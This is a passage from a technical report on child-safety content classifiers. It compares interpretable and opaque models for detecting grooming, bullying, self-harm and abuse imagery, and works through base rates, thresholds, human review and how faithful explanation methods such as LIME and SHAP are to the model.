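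A concept bottleneck model first scores named concepts, such as insults or threats, and then combines those scores with a simple model. A moderator who sees that the model has mistaken a joke for a threat can correct that concept and recalculate the result. The proxy systems for CSAM images, which combine estimates of nudity and age, have a similar structure. But the first step is often a neural network, in which case a person can see that it detected a threat but not why.

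### Grooming

Much of the research on detecting grooming uses chat logs from PAN-2012, a competition to identify sexual predators. Older detectors often counted words and passed the counts to a fairly simple model. *Toward Integrated Solutions* (An, Silva and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, notes that one of these models, Naive Bayes, remains relevant because it is easy to interpret, although it may oversimplify how words depend on one another. Most of the older detectors analysed complete conversations, when it was too late to protect the child, so their results are now mainly of historical interest.

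*Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization* (An, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) tests models that read a conversation one turn at a time and can raise an alarm at any point. The test set, drawn partly from PAN-2012, has 11,733 normal chats and 69 grooming conversations. Annotators labelled each turn in the grooming conversations as an exchange of personal information, grooming, an approach or none of these. Only grooming and approach turns count as risky.

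The researchers compared a 2021 method based on BERT, a neural language model, with two versions of their own system. Both versions use RoBERTa, a similar model, and are trained on labels for individual turns. The second, SCoRL, is also rewarded during training for raising correct alarms early. The false alarms in the last column are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Model | Precision if the alarm must come on a risky turn | Precision if any alarm counts | Recall if any alarm counts | F1 if any alarm counts | Normal chats wrongly flagged |
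|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 4.7% | 21.5% | 100% | 35.5% | About 250 |
| RoBERTa with turn labels | 20.2% | 63.3% | 100% | 77.5% | About 40 |
| SCoRL | 47.5% | 54.8% | 98.6% | 70.5% | About 56 |

BERT-base's precision was only 4.7%, but that measure counts an alarm as wrong if it comes too early in a real grooming conversation. The model wrongly flagged only about 2% of the normal chats. Which model performs best also depends on the measure. SCoRL is best at raising the alarm on a risky turn, while the version without the speed reward is better at separating grooming conversations from normal ones.

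The labels mattered much more than the choice of neural network. When An and colleagues trained the same RoBERTa model with every turn in a grooming conversation labeled risky, it flagged so many normal chats that its F1 score was 1.9%. Labeling turns individually raised the score to 77.5%. Work on New York's power grid also gained more from better data than it could have from a new algorithm.

All these models are opaque, so the experiment cannot measure how much accuracy a simple model would give up. The turn labels would suit a concept bottleneck model, which would first identify the stages of grooming and then combine them into a prediction. However, only 77 grooming conversations in the training data have these labels, which is very few for learning the stages reliably.

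The test also needs a comparison with a crude rule based only on conversation length. Its grooming conversations average 2,050 turns and its normal chats 36, partly because the competition's organisers had cut the normal chats into segments. A rule that flagged every conversation after 150 turns would probably raise few false alarms, even though it has nothing to do with grooming. Without that rule's result, it is hard to know how much of a model's high recall comes from having more chances to raise an alarm.

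The base rate also strongly affected precision in this test. When the researchers kept only 690 of the normal chats, SCoRL's precision for alarms on risky turns rose from 47.5% to 81.9% with no change to the model.

Even good results on this kind of data may not hold for conversations with real children. *A Fuzzy Evaluation of Sentence Encoders on Grooming Risk Classification* (2025) notes that existing detectors mostly learn from decoy conversations, in which adults pose as children, and that researchers dispute how well these represent real grooming. In its tests, neural classifiers missed cases that used coded language and contained nothing sexually explicit. A list of sexual words would presumably miss these cases too, but an additive model that included the age gap and requests for secrecy might catch them.

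### Bullying

The most direct comparison comes from *Promoting security and trust on social networks* (García-Méndez and de Arriba-Pérez, 2024), which used 15,890 posts from X, half of them labelled "cyberbullying". The posts were not specifically by or about children. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini answered seven yes-or-no questions about each post, such as whether it contained insults, threats or sarcasm. A second model combined the answers with measures of style, including the post's length and emotional tone. This is close to a concept bottleneck model, although the style measures bypass the named concepts.

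For the second step, the researchers compared a single decision tree, which applies a series of tests to the features, with a random forest, which combines the votes of many trees. They then added word counts and repeated the comparison. The table gives their results for detecting bullying, with false positive rates calculated from their figures for harmless posts.

| Inputs | Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | False positive rate |
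|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts and style | Tree | 92.1% | 74.1% | 82.1% | 6.3% |
| Concepts and style | Forest | 87.7% | 81.2% | 84.3% | 11.2% |
| Concepts, style and words | Tree | 89.1% | 81.2% | 85.0% | 9.8% |
| Concepts, style and words | Forest | 94.1% | 86.4% | 90.1% | 5.4% |

With concepts and style alone, the tree's overall accuracy was 84.0% and the forest's 85.0%. If the team had set a tolerance of one percentage point, the tree would just have qualified for the Rashomon set. But the forest catches more bullying, while the tree wrongly flags far fewer harmless posts. A different threshold for flagging posts might have removed much of this difference, so the one-point gap in accuracy is weak evidence of which model is better.

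With word counts added, the forest's accuracy rose to 90.6%, compared with 85.8% for the tree. The forest also had higher recall and fewer false positives. It would catch about 52 more of every 1,000 bullying posts, so a platform would need a good reason to choose the tree.

However, the comparison may overstate how much accuracy a readable model gives up. The researchers grew the tree with a quick, step-by-step method suited to a continuous stream of posts. Rudin warns against judging all decision trees by such methods, because newer algorithms can search for trees that are both small and accurate. The tree might also not have been readable, because the researchers' settings allowed it to grow at least 50 levels deep. A team should therefore also try a small optimised tree and an additive model before deciding that it needs a forest.

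*AI-Enabled User-Specific Cyberbullying Severity Detection with Explainability* (Prama, Amrin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger gap. The study compared several models for classifying comments by the severity of the bullying, using data on 400 adolescents.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, a weighted sum | 73% | 81% | 77% |
| Random forest | 89% | 91% | 90% |
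| LSTM, a neural network that reads words in order | 97% | 98% | 97% |

The way the researchers labeled the comments undermines the conclusion, suggested by these figures, that a simple model gives up 20 points of F1. They added up scores for negative sentiment, bullying keywords and the recipient's vulnerability, then divided the totals into three severity levels, without asking people to judge how severe each comment was. That formula is itself an additive model, and it would achieve a perfect score on this test because it produced the labels.

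Some of the labels are also plainly wrong. One comment labelled "severe bullying" called Donald Trump a loser and a liar. The 97% therefore shows how well a neural network can reproduce a formula, and has little bearing on whether detecting bullying requires a neural network.

### Self-harm and other risks in chatbot conversations

Young people's conversations with chatbots involve risks that general safety filters often miss. *YouthSafe* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset of 12,449 short exchanges to test this. About a third came from real conversations that 15 people aged 13 to 21 chose to share, and language models wrote the rest. The categories include manipulation, sexual boundary violations and a combined group for self-harm, grooming and mental health. The researchers then trained a classifier, also called YouthSafe, and compared it with five general models on 2,921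 exchanges, 1,852 of them risky.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 91% | 5% | 9% | 1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 92% | 8% | 15% | 1% |
| Perspective | 70% | 23% | 35% | 17% |
| WildGuard | 89% | 44% | 59% | 10% |
| Aegis | 84% | 66% | 74% | 23% |
| YouthSafe | 88% | 89% | 88% | 21% |

The table gives general models' results using the researchers' own risk categories where the models could work with them. The false positive rates, which follow from the other figures, show that the models differed greatly in how readily they flagged exchanges. OpenAI's model missed almost all the risky exchanges but wrongly flagged only about eight of the 1,069 safe ones, while YouthSafe wrongly flagged more than 200. The area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all possible thresholds, gives a narrower gap of 0.77 to 0.94. OpenAI keeps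 upgrading its model, so the 2025 figures may be out of date.

Aegis is a fairer comparison because its false positive rate was close to YouthSafe's. YouthSafe caught 89% of the risky exchanges, while Aegis caught 66%. Yu and colleagues built YouthSafe by training Aegis further on their own examples, so the improvement came from more relevant data, not a more complex model. All six models are opaque, so the test doesn't show how well a simple model would do with the same training data.

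YouthSafe also had the advantage of being trained on the same kind of material that the researchers used for testing. The paper describes the training set as including all 8,450 exchanges written by language models, although 2,124 of those were in the test set. This is probably an error in the description, since the totals also fit two sets with no overlap. Anyone considering the model should still ask whether the sets overlapped, because testing a model on examples from its training makes it look more accurate than it is.

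The test combines self-harm with grooming and other mental health risks in a single figure. YouthSafe flagged 88% of these exchanges as risky but put only 59% of them in the right category. That difference would matter to a moderator whose only explanation is the category name, because a message about self-harm might arrive labelled "manipulation" or with no useful label.

In one of the exchanges YouthSafe missed, a young person told a chatbot about being bullied but didn't mention self-harm or danger. People could reasonably disagree about whether that exchange was risky. If they often disagree about such messages, the outcome is noisy, and Rudin's theory suggests that a simple model might lose relatively little accuracy. A team should test that prediction on its own data before relying on it.

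### Images

The case for opaque models is currently strongest for images. In the published comparisons for their children's image filter, Panchal and colleagues compared opaque models only with one another, but their results show that a larger model is not always more accurate. On the same 1,054 pictures, ShieldGemma-2, a Google model with about four billion parameters, was right 65% of the time. An image classifier from the design company Freepik was right 77% of the time and ran about 70 times faster. LlavaGuard, with about seven billion parameters, was right 80% of the time, the same as the visual stage of Panchal and colleagues' filter.

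Adding the text stage raised the filter's accuracy by only about one point, to 81%. It helped more with pictures where any danger lay in the words. Among 44 of these, the full filter caught all 25 unsafe ones, compared with 21 for ShieldGemma-2 and 14 for LlavaGuard. But it also wrongly flagged eight of the 19 safe ones, and the sample is too small for firm conclusions.

Rudin argues that even image classifiers can be partly interpretable. A prototype network compares parts of a new picture with typical parts of its training pictures, then bases its decision on a weighted sum of the similarities. When it identifies a bird, it might show that the head and throat resemble those of a particular sparrow. Rudin reports that such networks were about as accurate as the opaque networks they were built from.

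A prototype network would be difficult to use for CSAM. If it were trained on confirmed abuse images, its prototypes would be pieces of those images, and the company could not lawfully show them to a user or most of its own staff. A prototype network that recognised ordinary objects or settings would avoid this problem but cover only part of the task. Named concepts, such as nudity and apparent age, are easier to share because a reviewer can discuss them without seeing the training images.

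### Running a fair comparison

A team choosing a classifier should start by testing every candidate on the same data. García-Méndez and de Arriba-Pérez report beating an earlier system by 41 percentage points in recall, but that system had worked on posts from Instagram, not X, and the different data could account for much of the gap. Even on the same data, the set-up can change the result. ShieldGemma-2's developers reported an F1 score of 64% on the pictures that Panchal and colleagues used, while the company measured 77%. The threshold, the instructions to the model or the exact selection of pictures might explain the difference.

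All messages from one conversation should go into the same set, either training or test. Otherwise, a model can score well by recognising a conversation it has already seen. Preferably, all of a user's conversations should also be in the same set, because people repeat their own phrases. The team should include at least one deliberately crude rule, such as flagging long conversations, to check that a classifier cannot pass the test without detecting the harm.

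The simple models need as much care as the complex ones, which means letting experts suggest features, trying several model types and adjusting the settings of each. Rudin acknowledges that this takes expertise and that finding the best small model can be a hard computing problem, but CORELS needed less than a minute for the Broward County data. If a vendor spends six months on a neural network and an afternoon on a word list, the difference in accuracy will mostly reflect the difference in effort. The comparison would also be unfair if someone who favors simple models tested a carefully built rule list against a neural network that was not trained on any relevant examples.

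The labels need checking too, preferably with young people. In the YouthSafe data, adult researchers decided which exchanges were risky, and three language models helped to check the artificial ones. In one exchange, a young person hoped to marry someone and the chatbot replied encouragingly. The researchers counted this as undue influence, but teenagers might see it as harmless support. A team could ask a panel of teenagers to label a sample independently, leaving out any material that could distress them. If the panel and the adults disagree on 15% of the sample, a two-point difference between classifiers may mean little.

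Teenagers' language also changes quickly, so a team can train its models on messages up to a certain date and test them on messages from several months later. A simple model may lose accuracy faster if it depends on particular words, but its owner can see which words have gone out of date and replace them. The bullying detector from García-Méndez and de Arriba-Pérez instead updates itself as newly labelled posts arrive. This may help it keep up with slang, but an explanation of last month's model may then no longer apply.

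Tests in other languages are just as important. *An Explainable Multimodal Framework for Detecting Harmful Content in Code-Switched Children's Media* (Guillermo, Catapang and Oco, 2026) gives the example of a video with the English title "Let's play" whose soundtrack adds "sa apoy", Tagalog for "with fire". A detector that handles only English would classify it as safe. Standard language models also tend to split Filipino words in the wrong places, because Filipino builds long words from smaller parts. Guillermo and colleagues plan to test their system on 500 videos that mix Filipino and English, then try it on other language pairs.

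In a 2022 study, BERT and RoBERTa did very well at finding harmful content in their training data but failed completely on the material they were meant to classify. Complex models can therefore lose their advantage when the data change. A team that serves several countries should report accuracy separately for each language.

Finally, the team should compare recall at the same false positive rate. It can adjust each model's threshold until the model wrongly flags, say, 1% of the harmless messages in a separate validation set, then compare how many harmful messages each one catches in the test set. This would have shown which model did better in the first bullying comparison, where the forest had higher recall but wrongly flagged almost twice as many harmless posts as the tree.

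Measuring a low false positive rate requires many harmless examples. In the YouthSafe test, 1% of the safe exchanges is only about 11, so a few borderline cases could change the ranking. With 100,000 harmless messages, a rate of 0.1% would give about 100 false alarms to compare. The number of harmful examples also matters, because a single conversation in the grooming test changes recall by 1.4 percentage points. Looking at the cases that only one of the two models got right can help a team decide whether a small gap is real.

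The team also has to decide how much recall it would give up for a model that people can read, based on how serious missed cases and wrongful flags are. It should set this tolerance, the ε in the Rashomon set, before it sees the results, because afterwards it could too easily choose a figure that favours the model it already wanted.

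## Setting the threshold and counting the errors

A gap of a few points between two classifiers looks small in a test, but on a service with millions of users it can mean thousands more wrongly flagged people. The number depends on the base rate b, the recall r and the false positive rate f. A share b of all items is harmful and the classifier catches a share r of those, so correct flags make up rb of everything it scans. The other 1 − b is harmless and the classifier mistakes a share f of it for harmful, so wrong flags make up f(1 − b). Precision is the correct flags divided by all flags:

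precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

Suppose a platform scans 10 million images and 1 in 10,000 is abusive, so there are 1,000 abusive images and 9,999,000 harmless ones. The platform can choose between an opaque model and a simpler one, and can run the simpler one at either of two thresholds. All the figures are invented.

| Model | Recall | False positive rate | Abusive images found | Harmless images flagged | Precision |
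|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque | 90% | 0.05% | 900 | About 5,000 | 15% |
| Simpler, high threshold | 75% | 0.05% | 750 | About 5,000 | 13% |
| Simpler, low threshold | 90% | 0.3% | 900 | About 30,000 | 3% |

With the high threshold, choosing the simpler model harms children, because the platform misses 150 more abusive images than it would with the opaque model, and some of them may show abuse that nobody else knows about. With the low threshold, the platform finds as many abusive images as it would with the opaque model, but it flags about 25,000 more harmless ones. Strangers therefore look at more private photographs, probably including many family pictures of children. If each review takes 30 seconds, total review time rises from about 49 hours to about 258.

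Rearranging the formula shows why the false positive rate matters so much:

correct flags ÷ wrong flags = (r ÷ f) × b ÷ (1 − b).

Raising recall from 75% to 90% improves the ratio of correct to false flags by a factor of only 1.2, while cutting the false positive rate from 0.3% to 0.05% improves it sixfold. A vendor that advertises recall without a false positive rate therefore omits the number that mostly determines how many users its product will wrongly flag.

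### Why precision in a test does not carry over

On a balanced test set, with as many abusive images as harmless ones, the opaque model would have a precision of 99.9% and the simpler model with the low threshold would have 99.7%. On the live service, their precisions are 15% and 3%, because harmless images there outnumber abusive ones by almost 10,000 to one.

Real services can have even lower base rates. According to the European Commission's 2025 report on the temporary scanning law, Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified just over 26,000 as CSAM. A classifier with the 0.1% false positive rate claimed for Thorn's product would wrongly flag about 9.6 million of those items. Even if it caught everything Microsoft identified, its precision would be about 0.3%. The true base rate is probably higher, because Microsoft did not report using a classifier to look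 for new material. But even with ten times as much CSAM, precision would still be below 3%.

Hash matching largely avoids this problem because its false positive rate is very low. The Commission cites an estimate of at most 1 in 50 billion for PhotoDNA, which would mean less than one false match in Microsoft's 9.6 billion items. Google's reviewers still rejected about 0.5% of its hash matches in 2024. If Google's false positive rate is anywhere close to PhotoDNA's, chance resemblance between fingerprints is an unlikely cause. Perhaps someone had added the wrong images to a list, or the reviewers judged borderline images differently from the people who first verified them.

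### What a score of 0.9 means

A score of 0.9 means a 90% chance that the item is harmful only if the classifier is calibrated. With a calibrated classifier, about 90% of the items scoring near 0.9 are harmful, about 40% of those scoring near 0.4 are, and so on.

A model that is well calibrated on its test data can be badly calibrated on a live service. If half the test images were abusive, a score of 0.95 meant odds of 19 to 1 that an image was abusive. On a service where 1 in 10,000 images is abusive, the same score means odds of 19 to 9,999, a chance of about 0.2%. An image would need a score of 0.9999 to have an even chance of being abusive.

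This correction assumes that the abusive images in the test otherwise look like those on the service, and that the harmless images do too, which is rarely true. A team should also check the scores against live data. It can sort recent items into bands by score, ask reviewers to label a random sample from each band, and compare the share of harmful items in each band with the scores. It should repeat the check after every upgrade and when users' behaviour changes. For example, a popular song about suicide could prompt many harmless messages about dying.

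Calibration does not make a classifier good at finding harm. A model that gave every image in the invented example a score of 0.0001 would be perfectly calibrated but could not distinguish harmful images from harmless ones. Engineers can calibrate even an opaque model by adjusting its final scores, and moderators would then at least know how often flags with similar scores are correct.

### Different thresholds for different actions

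Once scores are calibrated, a team can work out a threshold for each action from the harm that mistakes would cause. Let p be the chance that an item is harmful, W the harm done by acting on a harmless item, and M the harm done by failing to act on a harmful one. Acting causes less harm on average when pM is greater than (1 − p)W, which means when

p > W / (W + M).

The threshold is 1% if failing to act on a harmful item is 99 times as bad as acting on a harmless one, and 50% if the two are equally bad. The ratios in this table are invented, and a real team would have to debate each one.

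| Action | Cost of acting on a harmless item | W : M | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue for review | A reviewer's time and some of the user's privacy | 1 : 99 | 1% |
| Show a warning or helpline | Annoyance, and users who learn to ignore such messages | 1 : 19 | 5% |
| Alert a parent | Lost trust, or danger if the parent is the problem | 1 : 1 | 50% |
| Suspend the account before review | Lost contacts, photographs or income | 9 : 1 | 90% |
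| Report to the police before review | A criminal investigation of an innocent person | 99 : 1 | 99% |

M covers only the extra harm that could happen while a case waits for a person to check it, because that check is usually the alternative to automatic suspension. So the last two ratios don't value an offender's account above a child's safety, though they may seem to. If a moderator can look within ten minutes, M is small and the threshold should be high. If nobody will look until Monday and the conversation suggests that an adult is about to meet a child, M is very large and the threshold should fall.

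The teenager's message "I just wanna die" was given an invented score of 0.38. If that score were calibrated, the platform would show a helpline number and send the message to a moderator, but would not alert a parent. With earlier messages about self-harm included, the score was 0.82, high enough to alert a parent under these ratios. Suspending the teenager would make no sense at any score, so a team needs to set thresholds for each harm as well as each action.

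For private messages in the EU, the temporary scanning law partly overrides this calculation because it requires human confirmation, even if the classifier's score is 0.999.

### How many reports prove relevant

Germany publishes some of the clearest police figures. Its Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024, of which 106,353, or 52%, were relevant under German criminal law, according to a joint 2025 press release from the interior ministry (BMI), the BKA and the government's commissioner on child sexual abuse (UBSKM). A 2025 parliamentary paper from the Bundestag gives 89,336 relevant reports for 2023, again about half.

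The proportion has changed little since. Meister (2026), in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, reported in June that the BKA was still receiving more than 500 reports a day from NCMEC and that about half had no criminal relevance. The article calls that half false reports, but the figure is not an error rate for classifiers, because NCMEC's reports can also come from hash matching and from users, and the German figures do not separate them. Companies may also have correctly identified some material that is lawful in Germany. Sweden told the Commission that not every report it receives describes a crime under Swedish law.

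Counting at a later stage gives a much lower figure. *Sexual abuse*, from heise online, quotes the BKA's president, Holger Münch, as saying that the office forwarded cases to state authorities 16,000 times in 2024. That is about 8% of the reports. The other 92% were not necessarily mistakes, because police may combine several reports about one person into a single case, and Münch also said that only 75% of leads result in a suspect being identified.

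| Source of the flags or reports, 2024 | Share that proved relevant | What counts as relevant | Does it separate classifiers from hash matching? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 99.5% | A reviewer confirms CSAM | Yes, hash matching only |
| Yubo | 87% | A moderator takes action | Yes, detection of new CSAM and grooming only |
| NCMEC reports to Germany | 52% | The report is relevant under German criminal law | No |
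| NCMEC reports to Denmark | 19% | Police open a case | No |
| NCMEC reports to Germany | 8% | The BKA forwards a case | No |

Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, provides the only one of these figures that concerns classifiers alone. Its 87% precision would be impressive on a service where grooming is rare. If 1 conversation in 10,000 were grooming and the classifier caught half of them, it could wrongly flag only about 1 in 130,000 harmless conversations to reach that figure. Grooming attempts may be more common on Yubo, or the company may use a high threshold and miss many of them, but outsiders cannot tell without knowing the classifier's recall.

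National totals are even harder to compare. Latvia counted 30 reports for 2024 because it leaves out those that did not lead to criminal proceedings, while NCMEC recorded 6,618 concerning the country. Belgium's total fell from 11,910 to 4,284 in the year it began counting only actionable reports. Austrian police check every report but keep no statistics on how many led to a final investigation report, according to a government answer published by the Austrian Parliament.

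Even a consistent series of figures can be ambiguous. Reports to Denmark rose from 7,556 in 2022 to 10,918 in 2024, while the number of cases its police opened fell from 2,474 to 2,097. The reports may have become less useful, or the police may have been unable to handle more. To find out how well classifiers work, governments would need to record how each report originated and why police closed it, distinguishing false matches from lawful pictures and untraceable suspects.

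### Weighing a missed child against a wrongful accusation

The Commission argues that scanning should not be judged by a minimum number of rescued children, because abuse damages a child's life so badly. It also accepts that some companies will choose settings that miss less abuse but raise more false alarms, which reviewers can then filter out. Critics give more weight to the people whose messages those reviewers read. Meister quotes Donata Vogtschmidt, a Left party member of the German parliament, who says the false reports intrude on the intimate privacy of minors in particular. Breyer objects that the Commission cannot show a link between mass scanning and convictions.

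The Commission is right that no single number can settle the matter, but every threshold implies a number of false flags that a company will accept for each additional abusive image found. In the invented example, lowering the simpler model's threshold finds 150 more abusive images and wrongly flags 25,000 more harmless ones, or about 167 for each abusive image. A company that chooses whether to lower the threshold is deciding whether that exchange is worthwhile, and it should be able to defend its decision to a regulator.

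Both sides tend to overstate what the counts mean. Finding an image does not necessarily lead to rescuing a child. Austria received 18,276 reports in 2024 and identified six children on the basis of NCMEC's reports. The Commission says that EU countries identified thousands of children, but the 19,344 that Germany contributed for 2024 may include cases unrelated to the internet. But removing an image spares the victim from having more people see it, even if the police never identify anyone.

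If a reviewer clears a false flag and the user suffers no consequences, the flag is not an accusation, but the user still loses some privacy, which is what Vogtschmidt objects to. A correct flag may lead to someone very unlike the offender people imagine. The Lower Saxony Interior Ministry's *Cybercrime und Kinderpornografie in Niedersachsen 2025* attributes many investigations into the sharing of such material to "digital naivety".

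False alarms can also harm children by using up investigators' time. Heise online describes BKA officials as already overwhelmed by the number of reports. In 2023, Swedish police ran a national operation to deal with NCMEC reports that they had not prioritised, some dating from 2018. If one of the 2018 reports concerned continuing abuse, the child may have waited five years for help. Even someone who cares only about reaching abused children therefore has a reason not to set the threshold as low as possible.

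Some critics would object even to a perfect classifier, because it would search the messages of people whom nobody suspects. Changing the threshold would not resolve that objection, but scanning only suspected users could, and the European Parliament wants the permanent law to require this. It would also greatly improve precision. If 1 in 100 images from suspected users were abusive, the opaque model's precision would rise from 15% to 95%, and the simpler model's, with its low threshold, from 3% to 75%. The simpler model would then be far easier to defend. However, the platform would no longer find offenders who had not already attracted suspicion, and they may be the ones it most needs to find to protect children.

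### Searching with one model and deciding by other means

A platform can use an opaque model to search for harmful content and leave the decision to human reviewers who follow published criteria. If the search has recall r₁ and false positive rate f₁, the reviewers have recall r₂ and false positive rate f₂, and their mistakes are independent, the whole system has recall r₁r₂ and false positive rate f₁f₂.

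Suppose reviewers confirm 98% of the abusive images they see and wrongly confirm 1% of the harmless ones. Each image again takes 30 seconds to review. The table also includes the opaque model at a lower threshold, where it catches 95% of abusive images at a false positive rate of 0.3%. These figures are also invented.

| Model used to search | Images to review | Review time | Abusive images confirmed | Harmless images wrongly confirmed |
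|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque | 5,900 | 49 hours | 882 | 50 |
| Opaque, lower threshold | 30,950 | 258 hours | 931 | 300 |
| Simpler, low threshold | 30,900 | 258 hours | 882 | 300 |

Without review, choosing the simpler model would mean acting wrongly on 25,000 more images. Review reduces that difference to 250 wrong decisions, but the simpler model then requires about 208 more hours of work. A platform that can pay for those hours could reasonably choose the simpler model for some harms, although 250 wrongful accusations would still be hard to justify for CSAM.

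Lowering the opaque model's threshold finds 49 more abusive images for the same extra work, which is more than four hours of review per additional image. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on what else the reviewers could be doing. If new cases already wait three days, the longer queue could delay help in the other 882 cases.

For grooming, the criteria might require a moderator to find an apparent adult asking a child for secrecy or sexual pictures before suspending anyone. The opaque model could still rank the conversations, but its score would not count as evidence. These criteria will miss some offenders who use coded language, so moderators also need a way to send a specialist worrying conversations that do not meet the criteria.

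German police already use readable criteria to sort reports. In Lower Saxony, just under 15% of the NCMEC cases that arrived from the BKA in 2025 were marked as priorities. The grounds include signs that people filmed themselves or others, and a suspect's relevant police record. An officer can check either of these and correct any errors.

The arithmetic for two stages probably underestimates errors, because people and classifiers often make mistakes on the same images. Both may mistake an adult who looks 16 for a child. Reviewers who see 33 harmless images for every abusive one may also start to dismiss flags too quickly. A team can test for this by secretly mixing cases with known answers into the queue, using lawful material where the reviewers' work allows it.

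Sometimes nobody does the second stage. *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist* (Meister, 2026) describes how the BKA accused a hosting company of distributing child pornography because of two legal YouTube videos, apparently including a documentary about the film composer Hans Zimmer. The police had evidently not checked the videos, though watching them could have prevented the accusation. The BKA admitted the mistake only after journalists asked about it.

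Reviewers cannot recover the images that the classifier missed, and they will rarely find out how many there were. In the invented example, the opaque model misses 100 abusive images, which remain among almost 10 million that it did not flag. A random check of 10,000 unflagged images would have only about a one in ten chance of finding any of them. The team can learn more by sampling images just below the threshold, where missed cases are likely to be concentrated, and by checking whether the classifier had already scanned material that users later report.

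## Producing an explanation and checking that it is true to the model

A reviewer who has to confirm or clear a flag often wants to know what caused it. If the model is opaque, engineers have to estimate the cause afterwards with a separate method. The result is called a post hoc explanation, and it can be wrong about why the model flagged the content even when the flag is correct.

Faithfulness is how far an explanation reflects what the model relied on, while plausibility is how convincing people find it. Anyone can judge plausibility by reading the explanation, but testing faithfulness usually requires running the model again on altered inputs.

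Suppose the teenager had written "I just wanna die lol" and an opaque classifier gave the message a score of 0.35 (an invented figure). An engineer can delete "die", "lol" or both and have the classifier score what remains.

| Version of the message | Score |
|---|---|
| "I just wanna" | 0.05 |
| "I just wanna die" | 0.70 |
| "I just wanna lol" | 0.03 |
| "I just wanna die lol" | 0.35 |

### Methods that explain a score word by word

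LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), introduced in 2016, makes many copies of a message with random words missing, runs the classifier on each copy and fits a weighted sum that roughly reproduces the scores. Copies closer to the original count for more in the fit. The output is a weight for each word.

If the four versions above count equally, "die" gets a weight of +0.485 and "lol" gets −0.185. If the full message counts twice as much as a version missing one word, and four times as much as the version missing both, the weights become +0.43 and −0.24. The engineer chooses how much each version counts, so both results are valid.

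LIME has other weaknesses. For a long message it can test only a sample of the possible copies, so two runs may pick out different words. A weighted sum also cannot show that one word changes the effect of another. With equal weighting, the sum predicts 0.43 for the full message, which the classifier scored at 0.35. LIME also tests versions that people are unlikely to write, such as "I just wanna lol", so the classifier's scores for them may not mean much.

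SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It adds the words in every possible order and averages the change in score that each word causes.

| Order | Effect of "die" | Effect of "lol" |
|---|---|---|
| "die", then "lol" | +0.65 | −0.35 |
| "lol", then "die" | +0.32 | −0.02 |
| Average | +0.485 | −0.185 |

The two contributions add up to 0.30, the rise from 0.05 to 0.35. LIME with equal weighting gave the same numbers only because the example has two words. Shapley values always add up in this way, but a single value can still leave out useful information. The −0.185 for "lol" does not show that the word barely changes the score alone but halves it after "die", which a moderator would want to know.

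Calculating Shapley values exactly is rarely practical. A 20-word message has more than a million subsets of words, so the software usually estimates the values from a sample of them. The result also depends on what the software puts in place of a missing word, such as a blank or a random word.

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have altered the result. If the threshold were 0.30, deleting "die" would remove the flag, and deleting "lol" would double the score. The EU Court of Justice suggested something close to this for credit scores. A counterfactual is true of the model as long as someone ran the altered message through it, but it covers only that change. Most flags have several counterfactuals, and whoever picks one can make the decision look more or less reasonable. A counterfactual for a grooming flag could also show an offender what to leave out next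 time.

Gradient methods need access to the inside of the model, which a vendor's customers rarely have. A gradient measures how quickly the score changes when one of the input numbers changes slightly. Integrated Gradients moves step by step from an empty input to the real message and adds up these effects for each word. It tends to attribute the score to many words. In one example from *Beyond Accuracy* (Dhara and Sheth, 2026), a classifier was 99.7% sure that a comment was harmless, and the three words that contributed most were "away", "war" and "to". This explanation may be true to the model, but a moderator could do little with it.

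Many text models also calculate attention weights, which determine how heavily the model draws on each word at an intermediate step. Engineers can easily display these weights as highlights, but a word can have a large weight and still make little difference to the final score.

### Heat maps and similar cases

For an image, gradient methods produce a heat map that colours the areas with the most influence on the score. The map doesn't show what the model detected in those areas. Colour over a face might mean that the model estimated a young age, or that it reacted to the lighting. In Rudin's example, a photograph of a dog produces almost the same heat map for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute".

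A heat map is particularly hard to use for suspected CSAM because it can only be understood alongside the image. Only the few people who may lawfully view the image could use it, and it would draw their attention to what may be the most distressing parts. A system like Hive's, which deletes the image before classifying its embedding, would have no image to put the heat map on. An organisation that can lawfully hold the material could instead run tests automatically and report the results in words. For example, it could report that the score fell from 0.9 to 0.2 when software blurred the background, which would suggest that the model was relying on the background rather than the child.

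Another way to explain a flag is to show similar past items and what moderators decided about them. Software often looks these up after the classifier has produced its score, so they may not have influenced it. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a system that decides using votes from past cases. Each case adds one vote for its current label if the new item is similar enough to meet that case's own threshold. Showing a moderator these votes accurately explains how the system reached its decision, although the similarity scores come from a model that people cannot interpret. When the platform changes its policy, it relabels the cases without retraining the model.

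Showing a moderator similar cases of CSAM would raise the same legal problem as showing pieces of abuse images from a prototype network, and each viewing would harm the children pictured again. Similar messages about self-harm would come from other teenagers, who did not write them for a stranger to read. A platform could show a short written summary of each case instead, but then the moderator could not check how similar the cases are.

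### Measuring faithfulness

For text, the usual output is a highlighted passage, whichever method chose the words. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for such highlights, defines two measures that researchers still use. Let m(x) be the score of the full message x, and let r be the highlighted words. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone).

High comprehensiveness means the score drops sharply without the highlighted words, so the model relied on them. Sufficiency near zero means the highlighted words alone produce about the same score.

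If "I just wanna" stays fixed and the highlight is "die", comprehensiveness is 0.35 − 0.03 = 0.32 and sufficiency is 0.35 − 0.70 = −0.35. The positive comprehensiveness means that "die" raised the score. The negative sufficiency means that something outside the highlight, here "lol", lowered it. A moderator who saw only "die" highlighted would miss the main evidence that the teenager was joking.

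Benchmarks commonly treat lower sufficiency as better, so a highlight can score better because of this omission. If the highlight covered both words, comprehensiveness would fall to 0.30 and sufficiency would rise to zero, so the more complete highlight would score worse on both measures. A team should treat a clearly negative sufficiency as a warning and show the words that lowered a score separately from those that raised it.

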